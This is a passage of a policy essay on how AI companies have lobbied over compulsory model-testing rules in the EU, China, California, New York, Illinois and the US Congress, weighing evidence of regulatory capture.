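The AI Office might struggle to run many evaluations. It has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Those two teams together are smaller than UK AISI's technical staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office and can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

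American politics may be a bigger obstacle. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission fears tariffs, it has a reason to be lenient with American AI developers, even though they cannot refuse it access. The Commission would then be under political direction from a foreign government, to the firms' benefit.

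### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models but does not specify what makes an evaluation good. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, found no standards for the quality of such tests. They cite Meta, which tested whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests but not how it would behave with its safeguards removed. Because Llama 3 is an open-weight model, anyone can remove them cheaply. Rules that accepted only the test of harmful requests could let a dangerous model pass.

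The EU filled in such details through a voluntary code of practice. A developer that follows the code has a simple way to show that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part.

Participants were not on equal terms, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups that drew on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Model developers attended special workshops with the experts in charge. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants could submit questions in advance and vote on them, but could not speak or write comments. Campaigners got their own workshop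 only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) add that leading American companies later had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Oueslati works on AI policy at a nonprofit.

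Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the act. The workshops also had a practical justification, since only a few companies had trained such models and could explain what a proposed test would involve. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the act did not require the Commission to include campaigners.

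The consultancies that helped run the process all had ties to developers. One belonged to Accenture, whose AI arm later became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Insiders said the consultancies organised meetings and summarised comments. This work can influence a text, though less directly than drafting it. An expert on conflicts of interest told the campaigners that such ties were not illegal but could be problematic. The Commission did not reply to the campaigners before they published.

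### Refusing to sign as a bargaining tool

Because the code was voluntary, companies could threaten to reject it. In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign. A campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more bargaining power than it realised. It could make the code the official way of judging compliance even if no company signed, and companies would still have to obey the act. Economic models of voluntary agreements partly support this view, because in them a company should accept any code that costs it less than direct enforcement. But the threat of enforcement was weak in 2025, when the Commission's powers were a year away and the American government was attacking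 the act. Its mission to the EU sent a letter objecting to the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign and to send more requests for information to those that don't.

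### What the companies won

The clearest sign of influence is a change to the rules on discrimination. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft, in identical words, asked the drafters to make this optional, and the drafters largely did so in the third draft. They also softened the rules on copyright. For example, developers no longer had to investigate whether other people's datasets respected copyright, and instead had only to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

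Lobbying is a likely explanation for the changes, because two rivals asked for them in identical words and then got them. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the Commission was trying to reduce regulation generally.

The duty to use outside evaluators fared better. The third draft required an independent outside assessment before a model with systemic risk went on the market, unless the model was safe enough not to need one. The final code, published in July 2025, still requires developers to use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

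The second exception could be a serious loophole, because a developer that offers evaluators poor terms may well find nobody willing to do the work. The code also lets developers choose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Still, companies failed to remove the duty. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but that this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". X signed only the safety chapter, which also suggests that companies disliked other parts of the code more than testing.

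### Whether compulsion moved the pressure to the rules

The EU's experience partly supports the claim that compulsory testing shifts companies' pressure from test findings to the rules. Companies worked hard to shape the rules at every stage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) described lobbying against duties for these models while politicians were still negotiating the act. Campaigners believe that this lobbying moved several protections out of the act and into the voluntary code. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that five large technology companies spent more than €35 million lobbying the EU in 2025, although that covered all technology rules and most of it probably had nothing to do with testing.

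Companies also have a strong position in the EU's committee on AI standards. A campaign group found that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). If the committee eventually writes standards for testing general-purpose models, it could decide how hard the tests are.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's proposals for the 2026 package with companies' lobbying positions and blamed the companies for much of it. But the package left the Commission's rights to demand information, evaluate models and issue fines untouched. This suggests that companies had not captured the rules completely, since those rights would have been an obvious target.

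Voluntary testing is also subject to pressure from companies. American developers saw the draft of the White House's testing framework, but the public still hasn't. Campaigners in Brussels could compare drafts of the EU's code and show which sentences changed after which companies complained. This made company influence easier to see in the EU, so it looks worse there, relative to the American scheme, than it may be.

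### China's approval of chatbots

China requires checks before some AI services are released, but they are very different from those proposed for dangerous abilities. Rules from 2023 cover public AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", as Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. A company that offers such a service must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

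The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The pass marks come from guidance that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, which later became a national standard. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The regulator reviews the results and can test the model itself. Chinese technology companies sit on the committee's working groups and help write its standards, so they have some influence over what counts as a pass.

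A Chinese developer can hardly threaten the regulator, because it can't launch a public chatbot without the regulator's approval. But the regulator answers to the Communist Party, and a tester's independence from companies is worth much less to the public when it has no independence from the government. The regulator would have to count honest answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure, however little the developer had influenced it. And if a test showed that a model was very good at hacking, the state might prefer to keep the result secret and use the model.

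The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how often it finds serious problems or whether it treats politically connected companies more leniently.

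## How AI companies have lobbied over testing laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to submit to testing, but legislators have proposed several since 2024, and three states have passed related laws. Successive drafts of the state bills are public, as are some of the letters in which companies asked for changes. Readers can use these documents to check the prediction that compulsory testing leads companies to fight over the rules, and sometimes to see whether the companies got the changes they wanted.

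### What policy experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studies how AI companies influence American policy. It defines regulatory capture as companies causing a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

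| Channel | How it works | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions politicians consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials directly, for example in private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, whose work then influences policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
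| Status | Politicians defer to company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies fund campaigns or give officials gifts | 4 |

Companies can decide what a test consists of long before anyone drafts a bill. One think-tank executive said their voluntary safety policies in effect set the agenda for regulation. A legislator with no technical staff may write those policies into law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics.

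Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. One of the three thought this was not yet a goal because developers had yet to succeed commercially, but they have since done so.

The study's sample was not random, and none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Showing people a list may also prompt them to agree with it. The numbers count how many interviews raised a channel, not how well the channel works. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

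### California's first bill and Anthropic's list of requests

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and test their models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued a developer before any harm occurred. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring outside audits starting in 2028.

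On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature offering to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for a group that backed the bill, describes the amendments, so they can be compared with the changes Anthropic requested.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August amendments did |
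|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave an existing agency the power to issue guidance |
| Before any harm occurs, punish only missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe | Made it a factor in judging whether the developer took "reasonable care" |
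| Publish an edited safety plan instead of filing it with the Division | Required publication, and let the attorney general demand the full text |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed the penalty of perjury |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Removed them |

In the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Together, Anthropic's written request, the matching amendment and Wiener's acknowledgement are about as strong as evidence of political influence usually gets. Calvin adds that academics and open-source developers were also consulted, so Anthropic may not have been alone in asking for some of the changes.

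It is harder to say whether this was regulatory capture. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. When it first applied its own safety policy to a product, it found the policy ambiguous in many places, and a state agency with no experience of building AI models might require the wrong tests. Those are good reasons to keep the details flexible. But Anthropic also wanted companies to decide what went into their own plans, and wanted most enforcement to come after a catastrophe. A developer could then choose an easy test, and the state could object only once people had died or the danger was imminent.

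The amendments made the audit provisions stricter, however. They replaced optional guidance for auditors with binding rules, partly to protect auditors' independence, and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill could significantly reduce serious risks but listed the auditing provisions among its remaining concerns.

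Other companies still opposed SB 1047. Meta's state policy manager called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). More than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. The trade association CCIA (2024) joined a coalition that asked for a veto and said the amendments had made only marginal changes to the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford University, who also opposed the bill, thought the changes appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for academics or open-source developers.

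OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate such models. It cited the voluntary commitments that leading labs had made to the White House, and its own support for another bill backing the US AI Safety Institute, the voluntary tester that later became CAISI. OpenAI thus used the existence of a voluntary scheme to argue against a compulsory one, much as the economic models of self-regulation predict. It also argued that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, a fair point given how short of staff the federal tester has been.

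Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. Companies had opposed the bill, and eight California members of Congress, who had political reasons of their own, had also asked for a veto. Lobbying probably contributed to his decision, but how much is unknown.

### A second bill that lost its audits

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and others check their claims. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments to Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had followed the group's advice by adding outside assessments.

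By September they were gone. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and the first item on its list is the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Other changes were:

- The strictest duties now applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million.
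- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Some categories of incident had to be reported only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, and instead sent confidential summaries to a state office.

For the smallest company in the top tier, the maximum penalty therefore fell from 10% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. The same company could face a fine about fifteen times the lower figure under the EU's AI Act.

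This is the best-documented case of a testing requirement being dropped under pressure, because an official analysis gives the reason. The analysis doesn't name the opponents who objected to audits, but the groups it lists as opposing the bill, or opposing it unless amended, are trade and business associations such as TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. Wiener also had a practical reason to compromise, since the same governor had vetoed the previous bill.

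SB 53, which Newsom signed in late September, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a large group of policy researchers, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules and says that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. It also discloses that, since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California office that receives the companies' reports. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews expected this "revolving door" to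 speed up once regulation arrived. The moves don't show that anybody's advice was biased, but developers most want to hire the people who understand these laws well enough to improve them.

### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which required audits and banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was the closest any state had come to a release gate, although the developer would judge the risk first.

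The bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Companies urged New York to bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In December, Hochul sent legislators a version that crossed out the entire bill and substituted text much like California's, people who had seen it told The American Prospect. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* compared the two versions and found that Hochul's would let a developer release a model that had failed the developer's own safety tests. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

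Before the signing on 19 December, legislators won back some of what Hochul had removed, but not the main testing provisions, according to City & State (2025). *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Cooley, finds that the amended law omits both the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

The San Francisco Public Press says the rewrite demonstrates the power of wealthy industries, because it ran to 455 lines and copied large parts of SB 53 nearly word for word. By contrast, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate press release from one of the sponsors, presents the law as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies.

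Companies asked New York to use California's text and largely got it, so they probably influenced the law. New York's governor may have wanted the same text anyway, because one set of rules is easier to follow and enforce than two. Either way, a concession made in California carried over to New York. California's legislature had removed audits from its bill to satisfy opponents, and once New York used that bill as its model, anyone who wanted audits had to argue for adding them.

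### Illinois keeps a modest audit

Illinois also based its law on California's but added an audit requirement. Under the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other state requires these audits, which begin in 2028.

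OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The bill nevertheless passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

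TechNet's objection is weaker because the auditors only have to decide whether the developer followed its own published plan, not whether a model is safe. That is easier to audit, but a developer can pass by promising little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes the kind of vague commitment that some labs make, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find broken. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the law, told Dougherty that a company can do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous.

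Illinois requires an audit, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that corrupted audit reports in Gujarat. Illinois also has no equivalent of the unannounced repeat measurements that exposed the problem there.

OpenAI and Anthropic had understandable reasons to accept such a law. Both already publish safety plans, and a uniform, fairly mild standard may cost them less than several stricter ones. An OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel" in the absence of a federal one. The companies may also believe that audits are a good idea. Their support should still carry some weight, because most of the industry's lobbyists opposed the law, but Wei and colleagues cite press reports that companies which favour regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

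### A federal law still under negotiation

At the federal level, developers have mostly faced proposals rather than laws. Before President Trump signed the June 2026 order on testing, it reportedly contained a mandatory 90-day review. The signed version made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days. Both changes suited developers, but the administration already preferred voluntary standards. No public record connects the changes to a particular company's request, so for now they should be treated as a coincidence of interests. A Senate bill would have required access to models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it in September.

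That month the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a broader bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. Under the bill, developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, developers could challenge those decisions in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text. One of the four people who described the talks to Reuters was a lobbyist taking part in them. This shows that industry had access to the negotiators, but not what it obtained.

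The main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The choice matters for capture because "independent judges" could mean a public body, assigned auditors or firms that the developers hire.

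Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a rival plan in October. Under it, a federal standards agency would write the safety requirements, and both government and outside testers would examine models continuously. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so the summer's incidents seem to have influenced her more than the industry's arguments did. Democrats won the Senate in November, and Cantwell could chair the committee from January.

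Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and was circulating it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress.

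The two approaches to blocking a model differ in who has to go to court. In the Senate talks, the government would decide first and the developer would have to sue, whereas under Anthropic's bill the government would have to sue and prove its case. If a tester found serious but disputed evidence of danger a week before a launch, and a court took two months to rule, the first approach would probably keep the model off the market in the meantime, while the second would probably let people use it. "Imminent" is also a demanding standard, because a tester can show what a model can do but rarely when somebody will misuse it.

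The standard is nearly the same as the one Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter. That proposal would have let California act before any harm occurred only in response to missing or ignored plans, false statements or "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". Anthropic has supported more regulation than most of its competitors, but it has consistently opposed the power that would give a tester's findings the most force.

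The leaked bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so publicity changed at least one clause within days. The clause matters because a federal law with weak testing rules could cancel the audits in Illinois, depending on how Congress words it.

### An industry body modelled on financial regulation

Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would move the debate over AI testing out of legislatures. Industry would fund the body, as it funds FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, but testing would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

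FINRA's membership is compulsory and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules, but under Hassabis's plan membership would start as voluntary and become compulsory later. In the voluntary phase, the body would need the biggest developers to join, and each could refuse over a rule it disliked, as Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. If a law then made the body's existing rules binding, any concessions it had made to get developers to join would become law too. Congress could avoid this by requiring a public agency to review every rule before membership became compulsory.

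The body could also burden smaller companies. If ten members split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million but only 0.02% for one with sales of $50 billion. Fees proportional to revenue would remove this problem, so the fee schedule would be a good early sign of whose interests the body served.

The prospect of a mandatory phase would discourage developers from staying out of the voluntary one, but only if they believed it would happen. If developers join the voluntary phase and then lobby against the law that would make testing mandatory, the testing body becomes the kind of weak substitute for regulation that Maxwell and colleagues describe.

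### Money for lobbyists and candidates

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The figures are only a rough measure of how much industry lobbied on testing laws, because they cover every AI issue. They also don't show which positions industry took, because American disclosure forms list the subjects a lobbyist worked on but not what the client wanted.

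In 2023 no American law required AI testing, and the main federal measures were voluntary commitments. Even so, companies were already hiring many lobbyists because a law might pass.

Some money goes to advertising and elections. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 mentioned a trade association's $25 million campaign about good uses of AI. Another mentioned the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. The second expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

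Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, one of the two sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading developers and their investors are therefore funding both sides, though in very unequal amounts. Targeting one politician can also influence other legislators, who may decide that a testing bill is not worth the trouble, even if the election result doesn't change. That influence is hard to trace because a bill that is never introduced has no drafts to compare.

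### Weakening rules, burdening rivals or keeping tests voluntary

These cases differ in how well they support a claim of influence.

| Change | What companies are known to have wanted | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 lost its new agency and most early penalties | Anthropic asked for both in writing | Strong, since the sponsor acknowledged its concerns |
| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed it and trade groups sought a veto | Moderate, since members of Congress also asked for a veto |
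| SB 53 lost its audits | Trade groups opposed the bill | Strong for opponents as a whole, but not for any one company |
| The RAISE Act lost its audits and release ban | Companies asked for a law closer to SB 53 | Fairly strong, though uniform rules have other attractions |
| Trump's order became voluntary and shorter | Developers stood to gain | Weak, since the administration preferred voluntary standards anyway |
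| Illinois limited audits to a developer's own plan | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill | Weak, since endorsing a limit is different from asking for it |

There is good evidence that companies dilute compulsory rules. The pattern also partly fits the contest model, in which companies spend most where they have most to lose. Provisions that could have stopped a launch or led to large penalties before any harm were removed first, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois now all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. Audit requirements fit the model less well. They could not have stopped a launch by themselves, yet California and New York dropped them, and Illinois kept them with the support of two of the companies they will affect.

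There is much less evidence that developers want these laws to burden smaller rivals. Trade groups, which must also speak for small companies, mostly opposed the bills, and the main amendments to SB 53 exempted more companies from its strictest duties. The Illinois audits would barely affect a startup with $50 million in revenue. The rivals that might suffer are other large developers with weaker safety plans. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend the same. That could explain some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's support, but so could a sincere belief in audits.

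Companies have also worked hard to keep testing voluntary, so it is difficult to blame compulsion for the lobbying. OpenAI cited voluntary commitments in arguing against SB 1047, and the number of lobbyists grew before any testing law existed. Compulsion adds a public text, as in Brussels, so anyone can compare Wiener's amendments with Anthropic's letter line by line. With a voluntary agreement, there is no way to count the audits or penalties that developers persuaded officials to drop before the first draft.
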